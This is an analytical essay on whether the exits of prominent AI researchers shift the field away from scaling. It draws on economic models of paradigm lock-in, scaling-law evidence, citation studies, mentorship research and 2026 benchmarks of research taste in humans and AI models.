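Langford's methods can spread without him. The Chinese company ByteDance has tested a variant of the Full Bandwidth Transformer, and Langford reads its experiments as a sign that the variant might match a model twice its size. ByteDance did not need to hire anyone from Langford's group, because the group had published the method. When companies publish their research, ideas and people can end up in different places, so tracking only the people would miss part of the effect of a departure.

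### The cases side by side

| Who left | What they favoured | The old employer before the exit | The old employer afterwards | Where they went, and results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, OpenAI, 2020–21 | Scaling, with more safety research | Was already scaling | Kept scaling | Anthropic: frontier models since 2023 |
| Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | Control of very capable AI, later new ideas over size | Had left the team short of chips, by Leike's account | Dissolved the team | Safe Superintelligence: no model by the end of 2025 |
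| LeCun, Meta, 2025 | World models | Had turned to language models | Kept building language models | AMI Labs: research papers, no announced product |
| Silver, Google DeepMind, January 2026 | Learning by trial and error | No clear change | No clear change | Ineffable Intelligence: too early to judge |
| Shazeer and Jumper, Google, June 2026 | Language models; AI for biology | No clear change | Lost two more Gemini leaders in August | OpenAI and Anthropic: any effect is hidden inside larger teams |
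| Dean, Ghemawat, Vinyals and Le, Google, August 2026 | Automated research | Was trying to catch up with rivals | Released Gemini 4 under Kavukcuoglu | Discovery Loop: $1.2 billion raised |
| Langford, Microsoft, autumn 2026 | New training methods | Had moved his group into a division focused on scaling | States that the group's work continues | No new employer named in his account |

In three of the seven cases in the table, someone involved said the employer had begun to favour something else before the person left. None of the cases includes a clear change of direction that followed the departure and had no other obvious cause. The closest is OpenAI's decision to dissolve the Superalignment team, which affected one team and didn't change the company's main line of work.

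The people who left had less trouble continuing their research than Frank Rosenblatt did. LeCun raised a billion dollars for an approach that his employer had passed over. OpenAI, which pursues the approach he opposes, spent about three times as much on training compute in 2024 alone. A budget like LeCun's can sustain an unfashionable agenda, but it may not be enough to test it on equal terms.

These cases also give too favourable a picture of what happens to people who leave. Reporters wrote about them partly because the researchers raised so much money or joined such well-known rivals. A researcher who left to pursue an unusual idea, failed to find investors and took an ordinary job would not appear in the table, so the table is not evidence that good ideas usually find money.

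The cases also cannot show an effect on the field as a whole. That would require a comparison, such as a subfield similar to world models but whose most famous advocate did not leave their company. It would also require more time, since all but the first departure in the table happened less than three years ago.

The most useful evidence would be the share of its chips that each company gave to each line of research before and after a departure, but companies do not publish this. Some of the new ventures are at least as secretive. Even Physicl, which supplies data to world-model companies, knows little about what its customers plan to do with the data.

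## Why AI research stays with scaling

Leading AI researchers may keep the field on scaling by favouring projects and successors that fit their own beliefs. Or good results, suitable hardware and heavy investment may keep it there whoever is in charge. Departures are likely to change the field's direction only if the leaders are the reason it stays on scaling. Economists have formal models of both possibilities, which predict different effects when a leader leaves.

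### When scientists favour their own paradigm

*Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) models a field with two paradigms. One describes the world better, but nobody knows which. Senior scientists train students, who adopt their teacher's paradigm and never change it. A senior scientist chosen at random then decides whether each student gets tenure, a permanent university post. Students who are denied tenure leave the field, so the paradigm whose students get tenure more often gradually takes over.

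The outcome depends on four quantities:

- α is the chance that an unbiased evaluator would reject a student of the better paradigm.
- β is the chance that an unbiased evaluator would accept a student of the worse paradigm. The field's *power* is 1 − β, the chance of rejecting such a student. Power is high when good evidence exists and evaluators use it.
- ε is the strength of evaluators' bias towards their own side. If ε is 0.2, an evaluator from the worse paradigm is 20% more likely than an unbiased one to reject a better-paradigm student, and 20% more likely to accept a worse-paradigm one. For an evaluator from the better paradigm, both chances are 20% lower.
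- σ is the share of senior scientists who hold the better paradigm.

Without bias, the better paradigm always wins in the end, even if weak evidence makes it slow. With bias, it is certain to win only if power is at least α + ε/(1 + ε). If power is lower, the worse paradigm wins whenever σ starts below this threshold:

σ* = ½ × [1 − (1 − α − β) / (ε(α + β))]

The worse paradigm can survive because its supporters judge most of the students, and their bias outweighs the higher quality of work in the better paradigm.

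Suppose unbiased evaluators would accept 50% of students in the better paradigm (α = 0.5) and 45% of the others (β = 0.45), and ε is 0.2. The threshold is then about 37%, so the better paradigm will win if 40% of senior scientists hold it.

The model has no leaders, but it is easy to add one. If a dominant researcher who holds the worse paradigm decides a quarter of all cases, supporters of the better paradigm decide only 40% of the remaining three-quarters. That is 30% of the total, which is below the threshold.

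| | Share of cases that supporters of the better paradigm decide | Better-paradigm students who pass | Worse-paradigm students who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader in place | 30% | 46.0% | 48.6% |
| Leader gone, colleagues share the cases | 40% | 48.0% | 46.8% |
| Leader gone, like-minded successor takes the cases | 30% | 46.0% | 48.6% |

In this example, the leader's exit changes which paradigm wins unless the leader's power passes to someone with the same views. At a frontier lab, it would often pass to such a person, because the natural successor already works there.

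The timing of the leader's departure also matters because the better paradigm slowly loses supporters while the leader stays. If each senior scientist trains one student every five years, its share falls from 40% to the 37% threshold in about 22 years, and a later departure would not reverse the decline. Better evidence could reverse it even if the leader stays. In the example, this would happen if unbiased evaluators rejected slightly more than 57% of worse-paradigm students instead of 55%.

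Akerlof and Michaillat illustrate this with history. Copernicus published his theory that the Earth goes round the Sun in 1543, but it won few converts for almost a century. It spread quickly after Galileo's telescopes showed the moons of Jupiter and the phases of Venus. In medicine, the available evidence did not affect who became a surgeon. Statistics from 1961 indicated that radical mastectomy, a disabling operation for breast cancer, saved no more lives than smaller operations, but in 1968 it still made up 86% of surgical treatments for the disease.

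These cases show that the mechanism is plausible, but Akerlof and Michaillat chose them to fit the model. The model also assumes, as Planck believed, that nobody changes their mind, and the studies of evolution and plate tectonics contradict this. The closest match in AI is probably conference reviewing, where people whose papers were accepted go on to judge others' papers. The finding that outsiders enter coherent biomedical subfields less also fits, although the researchers who reported it saw little sign that stars used formal power to keep rivals out.

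### When each user makes an approach more attractive

A field can also get stuck without any bias. The economist Brian Arthur, in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), studied technologies that improve as more people adopt them. His simplest example is an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. Once slightly more drivers happen to choose one side, the others have a reason to join them.

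Arthur's main model has two technologies and two kinds of adopter, who arrive in random order. Each adopter picks the technology worth more to them at that moment. Suppose the adopters are AI laboratories choosing between approaches A and B. Each laboratory that adopts an approach adds half a point to its value for later adopters by building tools and finding out what works.

| | Value of A | Value of B |
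|---|---|---|
| Laboratory that leans towards A | 10 + 0.5 per earlier adopter of A | 8 + 0.5 per earlier adopter of B |
| Laboratory that leans towards B | 8 + 0.5 per earlier adopter of A | 10 + 0.5 per earlier adopter of B |

If the first five laboratories all happen to lean towards A, they all choose it. The sixth leans towards B, but A is now worth 10.5 to it and B only 10, so it chooses A too. Every later laboratory does the same, and A's lead keeps growing. If the laboratories had arrived in a different order, B could have won.

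The worse approach can also win, even if no laboratory chooses foolishly or favours a friend. Suppose each laboratory that adopts B adds a whole point to B's value. The first six laboratories would still choose A, because nobody has tried B. After 20 laboratories have chosen A, it is worth 18 points to a laboratory that leans towards B. If those 20 had chosen B instead, B would be worth 30 points to the same laboratory.

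If the director of the first laboratory, A's most famous champion, left after 20 laboratories had adopted A, the next laboratory that leaned towards B would still compare 18 with 10 and choose A. Even if everything the director's laboratory had learned disappeared, A would be worth 17.5 to that laboratory. But an early departure could matter. If the director of the fifth laboratory had left just before it chose, and the successor had leaned towards B, A would have led by three adopters instead of five and the contest would have stayed open.

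Arthur adds that a small subsidy will not revive a losing approach, but a large one can drive out the winner. In the example, a laboratory that leans towards B will choose it only if the subsidy exceeds eight points. The billion dollars that LeCun raised for world models works like such a subsidy, but nobody knows how much money would be enough.

The adopters in Arthur's model compare only what each technology is worth to them now, while a rich AI company can lose money for years on an approach that it expects to improve. Lock-in should therefore be weaker in AI than in the model. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption run out. If the gains from scaling run out, other approaches should become easier to start, whether or not leading researchers leave.

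Cowan (1990) applies the theory of path dependence to nuclear power. The US Navy developed light-water reactors for submarines, which gave them a long lead when a civilian market appeared. These reactors came to dominate the market, although Cowan writes that experts consider them inferior to other designs. Sceptics set a stricter standard for calling such cases a failure. According to an account of path dependence on FindLaw, lock-in is harmful only if people already know about a better alternative and could adopt it without high switching costs. Nobody has identified such an alternative to scaling, so AI may be locked in without any demonstrable harm.

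In *Research cycles*, Bramoullé and Saint-Paul (2010) describe how a field might leave an approach because work on it has become less rewarding, without anyone having to die or resign. In their model, researchers divide their time between improving existing fields and inventing new ones. Each further paper in a field is worth less than the one before, so people eventually do better by starting something new. If the new fields are attractive enough, so many people move into them that invention stops for a while, and then the cycle begins again. In the 2006 version, they also found that a stronger desire for citations leads to more new fields in the long run, because the founder of a field collects citations from everyone who follows.

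### The evidence that scaling works

The returns to scaling have been unusually easy to predict. The 2020 scaling-laws paper by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI described the fall in a language model's errors with simple power laws. Some of these trends held across more than seven orders of magnitude, according to Fortune (2025). For computing power the relationship was roughly:

error ∝ C^(−0.05)

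Here C is the computing power used in training. Using ten times as much computing power multiplies the error by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. Halving the error takes about a million times as much. The return on each extra chip is poor, but a company can estimate it before spending the money, which is rarely possible with a new idea. However, the formula predicts only the error on text, and is little help in predicting when a model will be able to write a program or prove a theorem.

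The scaling laws also influenced the leaders. Before the 2020s, most AI researchers looked for progress in new designs, according to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei have both said that the discovery of these laws led them to build much larger systems. Evidence about returns seems to have strengthened their belief in scaling, although gathering that evidence required people who already believed in scaling and had access to many chips.

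The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued more broadly in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that AI systems built around researchers' own knowledge of a subject had repeatedly done worse than general methods that used more computing power. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributed the pattern to the falling price of computation, which favors any method that can use more of it. The essay relies on a few successes chosen in hindsight, and it recommends search and learning in general, not language models in particular.

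Results in 2026 greatly strengthened the case for scaling. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about distances between points, and nine outside mathematicians verified the result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The next day, the community that maintains Lean, a language in which computers check proofs, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). These results do not show how much scale contributed, because such models owe their abilities to better training methods as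 well as to size. But they give a company good reason to continue on the same path, almost regardless of who leads its research.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on AI in 2025. Schneier on Security reported in March 2026 that they would probably spend $650 billion that year, largely on data centres and other infrastructure. A new research head inherits those buildings and chips, along with investors who expect to earn their money back.

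### What success can hide

The successes of scaling do not rule out a better approach that nobody has funded. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, not because they are better. Most components of deep learning existed decades before it succeeded, but ordinary processors were badly suited to it because they had to pass data back and forth through a narrow channel, whereas graphics chips could do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores for a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics chips.

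Hooker expects such effects to grow as chips become more specialised. In 2020 a new generation of chip took two to three years and $30 million to $80 million to develop, and it had to stay in use for more than three years to pay for itself. Manufacturers therefore design for methods that are already popular, which makes those methods cheaper and still more popular, as in Arthur's mechanism.

Hooker's example of an idea that hardware may have held back is the capsule network, a design intended to help computers recognise objects from different angles. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the specialised chips that most AI researchers use. Hooker acknowledges that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on other hardware, and capsule networks may have had other weaknesses. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips built for transformers could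 lead the field to neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage at once instead of writing it word by word.

In a later essay, Hooker also questioned how much model size itself contributes to performance. Dubach summarises the argument in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* with pairs of models in which the smaller one does better. For example, Meta's Llama 3 outperforms the larger Falcon in the versions compared below. The last row is the product of the first two, since training compute is roughly proportional to model size times the amount of training text.

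| | Llama 3 8B | Falcon 180B | Llama as a share of Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters (billions) | 8 | 180 | 4% |
| Training text (trillions of tokens) | 15 | 3.5 | 429% |
| Relative training compute | 120 | 630 | 19% |

The smaller model looks more than 20 times as efficient by number of parameters, but about five times as efficient by compute, because its developers trained it on far more text. That is still a large gain, and it came from better data and methods. But Meta also used the same methods to train larger versions of Llama 3, which did better still. New ideas and scale can reinforce each other, so a company that finds a better method may scale it up.

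The way researchers judge each other's work can also narrow research. *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* describes a self-reinforcing norm in which a handful of benchmarks define progress, scale is the preferred way to do well on them, and reviewers ask for large experiments. This norm resembles the bias in Akerlof and Michaillat's model, but thousands of reviewers share it, so one famous person's resignation would barely affect it.

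It also weakens the field's tests. Power, in their sense, is a test's ability to distinguish the better paradigm from the worse. A computer-checked proof is excellent evidence that the system that produced it works, but it can't show that a neglected approach would have done better with the same money. If only companies with billions of dollars can enter a contest, it has little power to compare their method with methods that nobody has funded. Small experiments are cheaper, but researchers at large companies can reasonably reply that many ideas stop working at larger scales.

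### Whether AI research has become narrower

If leaders or companies were keeping AI research to one approach, its topics should have become less varied. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos tested this in 2020 by analysing the text of AI preprints, and found that topic diversity had stagnated in the preceding years. Research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research, and it focused more on deep-learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power. Their data end before the present generation of language models.

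*Towards Industrial Convergence* has since looked at about 9,000 papers with shared code from four areas of AI. Purely academic teams still wrote most of them. But teams that combined academics and company researchers seemed to choose questions closer to those of companies, and did better with both their papers and their code. Ambitious academics might well choose to work with company researchers as a result.

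Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, measured the role of company money in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share of papers that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Papers with such funding were much more likely to be highly cited:

| Source of funding, 2018–2022 | Share of papers with high citation impact |
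|---|---|
| Companies | 12% |
| Public bodies and non-profit organisations | 4% |
| None acknowledged | 2% |

They also found that company-funded papers increasingly cite one another, but the difference from other papers is only about 2%, which is weak evidence that they form a closed circle. Company-funded papers are also cited more often than other papers, by a larger margin, but companies may fund people whose work would have attracted attention anyway. Yue found that this kind of selection explained most of a similar gap for papers with company authors.

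The counts probably understate companies' role because they come mainly from acknowledgements, and Google employees have little reason to thank Google for money. The data also exclude NeurIPS. Even so, if companies fund about a tenth of conference papers, they cannot control the field through grants alone. Their published results and the models they release probably have more influence.

Growth alone can also make a field resistant to new ideas. According to *Innovation by Displacement* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025), Chu and Evans (2021) found that established works in large fields persistently crowd out newer ones, a pattern they call "durable dominance". When thousands of papers appear every month, people cannot read them all and tend to rely on well-known ones.

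*The Gerontocratization of Science* (Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a simulation in which authors find some papers at random and others because they are already widely cited, while the literature grows exponentially. Growth was enough to keep the most cited papers at the top for longer. In real data from many disciplines, the list of the 50 most cited papers also changes less from year to year than it used to. The papers that together collect 80% of citations have become a smaller share of the literature, and their average age has risen by almost five years in nearly every discipline studied.

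The simulation has no leaders, companies or chips, so a stable canon is not evidence that any of them is holding a field back. AI research has grown very fast and should be prone to the same effect. A stable canon is also weak evidence about research agendas, because researchers can cite a famous work in a paper's introduction and then try something quite different.

Biomedical data suggest that dominance by a star makes a subfield less stable. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* examined 28,504 subfields and found that attention suddenly collapsed in 4,480 of them. Collapse was more likely where star scientists had written a larger share of the papers, and also where citations came mainly from a closely connected group. Subfields whose ideas had spread unusually little had about 74% higher odds of collapse than those whose ideas had spread unusually widely.

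Research on heart regeneration is an extreme example of leaders keeping a false belief alive. Piero Anversa and close collaborators led the field and sat on the boards of important journals, until others failed to repeat the results and journals retracted more than 30 papers. By contrast, rival companies in several countries have repeated the main results on scaling, so it is unlikely that a few leaders are sustaining a false belief. Funding can still continue after researchers lose confidence in an idea, however. More than 80% of the subfields that collapsed went on to receive new grants, and their funding fell more slowly than it had risen.

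### What researchers say about scaling

In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. The field has stayed with scaling despite these doubts, which suggests that belief in scaling is not the only reason.

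There are three reasons not to read too much into the survey. Most respondents were academics, who do not decide how frontier labs use their chips, so a small group that believes in scaling could still control those decisions. Someone can also doubt that scaling will produce general intelligence but still think it is the best investment for the next two years. Finally, the survey predates the results of 2026, and some respondents would probably answer differently now.

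Sutskever's change of mind is a better test of leaders' influence, because few people had done more to promote scaling. *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes him telling Reuters in late 2024 that the field was "back in the age of wonder and discovery". In the November 2025 interview, he said companies had liked scaling because it gave them a low-risk way to spend money, while research into new ideas might produce nothing. He also thought scaling had absorbed so much attention that everyone had begun to do the same thing. Spending on AI infrastructure continued to rise after the interview. His support was evidently not essential, although other leaders who believed in scaling still ran large companies. Sutskever had an interest in the argument, since his own company was betting on new ideas.

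Much of the industry cites Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", the best-known argument for scaling, but Sutton has also become a critic of language models. In a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that they imitate what people write and do not learn from the consequences of their own actions. He expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson. Like LeCun, he objects more to what companies are scaling than to using large amounts of computing power.

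### How to tell the explanations apart

Around 2024 companies began to change direction within scaling, putting less emphasis on ever larger models and more on "inference scaling", which lets a model do more computation before it answers. Transformer, a publication about AI, attributes this to a shortage of computing power, because companies did not have enough to both greatly enlarge the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and run their models and experiments. OpenAI was under pressure to release something better by the summer of 2025, and a reasoning model was the quicker way to do it.

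Press reports described early work on reasoning at OpenAI in November 2023, while Sutskever was still there. The company released its first reasoning model in September 2024, four months after he left. Competition and limited hardware explain the change better than his departure does. This case is only a partial test, because companies were still adding computing power, just at a different stage.

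Other observations would separate the explanations more clearly:

| Observation | If leaders keep AI on scaling | If results, hardware and money do |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who doubts scaling takes over a lab's research, with the same chips and investors | Other approaches soon get a much larger share of the chips | Little changes, or the lab returns to scaling when it falls behind |
| Growth in computing power slows while the same leaders stay | Labs keep looking for gains from scale | Labs move people and chips to new methods |
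| New chips make a neglected method cheap | Only labs whose leaders like the method adopt it | Most labs adopt it within a few years |
| A neglected method wins at equal training cost | Adoption depends on who runs each lab | Adoption depends on the size of the gain |

The first observation is hard to make because companies seldom change only their research head. Langford, for instance, said his group's work on new training methods ended because Microsoft AI's leaders had a scaling-only philosophy, but Microsoft's contract and strategy had also changed.

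A slowdown in the growth of computing power may provide a clearer test. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems is growing 3.55-fold a year, mostly because companies spend more each year. On this trend a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030, which the post considers unlikely unless AI becomes much more capable before then. Once spending stops rising, growth would fall to about 1.4-fold a year, the rate at which chip performance per dollar improves. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase that took six years would then take 22. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also expects a slowdown, because larger projects take longer to build and investors will want to see returns before they pay for the next one.

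Such a slowdown would reduce the returns to scaling at every frontier lab at about the same time, while many of the same people were still in charge. If the labs then moved most of their research to other methods, it would be hard to argue that their leaders' beliefs had kept them on scaling. If they stayed with scaling for years while smaller groups found better methods, those beliefs would look much more important.

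Researchers could study how labs respond to new methods without waiting for a slowdown. They could collect published experiments that compare a new method with the standard one using the same amount of training compute, then record which companies later used the new method in their own published work. If the size of the gain predicted adoption equally well before and after a company changed its research head, the person in charge would seem to matter little. But leaders also help decide which methods get a fair trial, and a frontier lab whose leaders had dismissed an idea would have no experiment to publish. The study would therefore need to include methods that universities and small companies had tested.

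## How judgement about what to research is passed on

When a research head leaves a frontier lab, the lab keeps its chips, code and investors, but someone else has to decide which experiments to run. That decision depends on research taste, which people find hard to write down. If taste passes mainly from person to person, the lab could lose more than you would guess from the papers and code it keeps.

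### Choosing one experiment out of three

Suppose a team has 1,000 hours on an AI chip, enough for one experiment, and wants to reduce a language model's errors. It can tune the settings of its current method, try a new design from a recent paper, or clean the training data. The team compares these options by multiplying how much each would reduce errors if it worked by the chance that it works.

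| Experiment | Reduction if it works | Chance, judging by papers | Expected reduction | Chance, according to an experienced colleague | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tune the current method | 1% | 90% | 0.9% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Try the new design | 5% | 60% | 3% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Clean the data | 4% | 50% | 2% | 50% | 2% |

Based on the papers alone, the team should try the new design. The colleague advises cleaning the data instead, having heard that two other groups tried the design and quietly gave up. The colleague also suspects that the improvement reported in the paper is no larger than the usual difference between two identical training runs. Little of this is published, because people seldom write up failures. If the colleague is right, following the advice raises the expected reduction from 0.5% to 2%.

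In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) observed this kind of caution in human experts who planned machine-learning experiments on a fixed budget. The most successful began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Jaffe and Sherburn treat taste as a multiplier on computing power, so a researcher who reaches the same score as another in half the chip time has twice the taste.

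Their measure covers only part of the skill. *TastyBench*, an early project to measure research taste in AI models, separates strategic taste, which is choosing what problem to work on, from tactical taste, which is choosing how to approach it. A research head mostly needs strategic taste, and it may take years to find out whether the problem was a good choice.

### What students get from their mentors

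In 1977 the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman reported that 48 of 92 American Nobel laureates had worked as graduate students or assistants under other laureates. Merton's *The Matthew Effect in Science*, which draws on her interviews with laureates, reports that they typically thought they had learned to recognise important problems during their training.

The count alone cannot show that they were right, because gifted students get into the best laboratories and a famous mentor may draw attention to a student's work. Larger academic family trees are also weak evidence. The Intrinsic Perspective's *Yes, scientific progress depends on like a thousand people* cites an analysis that placed 702 of 736 laureates in one academic lineage. But every supervisor had a supervisor, so a tree that goes back far enough will also include many scientists who never won a prize.

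In *The role of mentorship on protégé performance*, Malmgren, Ottino and Amaral (2010) counted how many students each of 7,259 mathematicians who graduated between 1900 and 1960 went on to train. This number is higher among mathematicians who publish more and among members of the US National Academy of Sciences. They compared the real data with what chance would produce by shuffling the links between mentors and students 1,000 times, keeping the dates the same.

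Students whose mentors trained fewer than three people later trained 37% more students of their own than expected by chance. When mentors trained ten or more, students from the first third of the mentor's career trained 29% more than expected, and those from the last third trained 31% fewer.

The mentors' lasting ability cannot explain the gap between early and late students, because the same people trained both. Malmgren and colleagues suggest that busy mentors may give later students less time (a teaching effect) or that ambitious students may prefer younger mentors (a selection effect). Either way, the students a famous mathematician trains near retirement may not be the best placed to carry on the work. However, the study measured how many students people trained, not how well they chose problems.

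In *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) tried harder to separate teaching from selection. From data on 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, they matched mentors who would later win a scientific prize with mentors who would not. They matched them on 11 characteristics that students could have seen at the time, such as citations, number of students and the rank of the university, so both groups should have attracted similar students. The table compares students who graduated before their mentor's prize with students of the matched mentors who did not win one.

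| Outcome for the student | Ratio in the raw data | Ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Won a scientific prize | 5.2 | 2.1 |
| Joined the National Academy of Sciences | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Did both and ranked in the top quarter for citations | 5.4 | 1.5 |

The two groups of students got first jobs at similarly ranked universities. Students of future prizewinners started more slowly, with 28 citations a year against 37 for the other group, and moved ahead only about ten years after graduating. If their mentors had just picked the most obviously talented students, one would expect those students to have led early on.

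Selection could still explain part of the difference. A student who visits several laboratories can learn things about a mentor that citation counts don't measure. Some mentors had also won their prizes by the time their former students pulled ahead, and a prizewinner's nomination probably helps. But the adjusted ratios may be too low, because they control for the students' own citations, which good teaching might have raised. Based on the study, teaching likely has an effect, but its size is uncertain.

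Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote only a small share of their papers with them. Ma and colleagues suggest that mentors pass on what Zuckerman called "tacit information", such as how to select a problem, and that students can apply it to any topic. It may also be that success gave these students the freedom to start their own line of work. If Ma and colleagues are right, a dominant researcher's judgement can last longer than their research agenda, because the best students apply it to other topics.

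Learning from several people seems to help too. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) followed more than 95,000 scientists and found that students with several supervisors later trained more students of their own. Those whose supervisors had very different expertise were more likely to train many students, but also more likely to train none.

### How judgement spreads in AI

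Geoffrey Hinton's academic descendants are an example of influence through doctoral and postdoctoral training. Yann LeCun worked with Hinton in Toronto in the late 1980s and later supervised Koray Kavukcuoglu's doctorate at New York University. Ilya Sutskever wrote his doctoral thesis under Hinton. All three built careers on neural networks, but they now disagree about which research to pursue. LeCun works on world models, Sutskever is looking for new ideas instead of more scale, and Kavukcuoglu runs the development of Gemini, the kind of model LeCun doubts.

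All of this work continued after Hinton left Google in 2023. His approach survived there because he had already trained people who believed in it. Selection also played a part, since students who chose to work with Hinton in the early 2000s, when neural networks were unpopular, presumably had some faith in them already. Students who arrive after a supervisor has left don't get the same benefit, as the universities that lost AI professors found.

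Supervisors also pass on old habits. Lingfei Wu, a senior author of the study on ageing scientists, learned network theory in graduate school and now recommends 20-year-old papers to students, according to Pittwire.

In companies, new staff learn what to research by watching which proposals their team turns down. They can also read about failed experiments that outsiders never hear of. A team probably keeps this knowledge after its leader leaves if most members stay, but it loses much of it when colleagues leave together, as Jeff Dean's co-founders did.

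Hiring can turn one person's judgement into a routine. MATS, a fellowship in AI safety research, lets its research groups test applicants' research taste by asking them to evaluate an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that about 394 of some 600 applicants who had reached the third stage for empirical research took the test in the summer 2026 round. Such a test can stay in use after its designers leave, and it will then keep favouring applicants who reason as the designers did unless somebody revises it.

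Conference reviewing depends even less on any one person, because thousands of people do it. It is also a noisy way to pass on standards. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that reviewers at NeurIPS in 2021 agreed on 75.8% of decisions. Two reviewers who each accepted a quarter of papers at random would still agree 62.5% of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones.

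Essays and code last longest, though they leave out most of what the colleague in the example knew. Richard Hamming, a mathematician who had spent 30 years at Bell Labs, gave a talk in 1986 on how to choose important problems. He died in 1998, but *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), a study of AI research agents, still cites the talk to explain what taste is. People can also keep using an essay in a way its author no longer supports, as they have with Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson".

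### Whether AI systems can judge research ideas

Several groups have trained language models to predict which research will succeed. Wen and colleagues gave a model descriptions of two AI methods and asked which would do better on a set of tests. They trained it on 6,000 pairs from earlier papers and let it search the literature. On 1,585 newer pairs it was right 77% of the time, while the same model without the training did little better than guessing. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) describes a much smaller model trained on a similar task, with results from public leaderboards.

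Other groups used a research community's judgements as the correct answers when training or testing models. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained models to predict which of two papers from the same field and period had more citations. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (Gong, Li and Zhou, 2026) trained models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published a piece of research, given only its question and theoretical framing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether existing models could predict which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers preferred.

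| Study | Score of the best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 45 pairs on language processing | 64.4% | Panels of five experts: 48.9% |
| Mule and colleagues | 77.1% | GPT-5, without special training: 61.1% |
| Tong and colleagues | 82.7% | GPT-5.4, without special training: 81.6% |
| Gong and colleagues, management research | 59.2% | Journal editors and board members: 41.6%; leading models without special training: 31.1% |
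| Baig and colleagues | 60% | Other researchers: 77% |

Guessing would give 25% in Gong and colleagues' test and about 50% in the others.

The models' victories over human experts are less impressive than they look. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, the model got 29 pairs right and the experts 22, but each expert spent only about nine minutes on a pair. Gong and colleagues removed the methods and results from the research they showed editors, so the editors lacked much of what they normally rely on. Time was also short in *TASTE*, the one test that humans won. A reader commenting on the paper estimated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal.

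These scores also measure different abilities. Wen and colleagues' model predicted experimental results, which are facts about the methods. A model that predicts citations or journal tiers has learned what a community rewards, and would score well even if the community were wrong about which research is good.

Models do worse when they have to come up with the ideas. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. On average, the proposals matched the human papers' ideas only 18% as well as the human papers matched each other. The proposals often addressed the same problem as a human paper but seldom took the same approach.

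Zhong and colleagues tested whether proposals that resemble no human paper might be neglected opportunities. They asked 11 reviewers to rate a mix of papers and proposals without knowing which was which. The unmatched proposals scored 47 out of 100 for expected success, compared with 72 for unmatched human papers. They conclude that the proposals were weaker, not just different. But nobody ran the experiments, and reviewers who share a paradigm might well underrate an idea from outside it.

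Kanke had six models read seven recent papers, propose 415 small experiments and rank them, then had other AI agents attempt them all. AI auditors judged 194 to be sound, valuable and new. The models' top-ranked experiments matched the auditors' favourites more often than random picks did, but Kanke could not show that they were better than the experiment each model wrote down first.

The best results come from tactical taste. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models and 24 human experts eight machine-learning problems, with 40 hours of chip time for each attempt and the same AI assistant to write the code. The best expert needed 2.3 times as much chip time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% range 1.15 to 4.37). Neither the 540 model solutions they classified nor the experts' solutions contained a truly new component.

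However, Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems and told everyone how they would score the solutions. When they hid the scoring method on four of the problems, an earlier model's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. At the leading companies, people still seem to decide what to research. Kanke cites a risk assessment by the evaluator METR, which found no evidence that any of four frontier labs relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

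### Old judgements and cheap experiments

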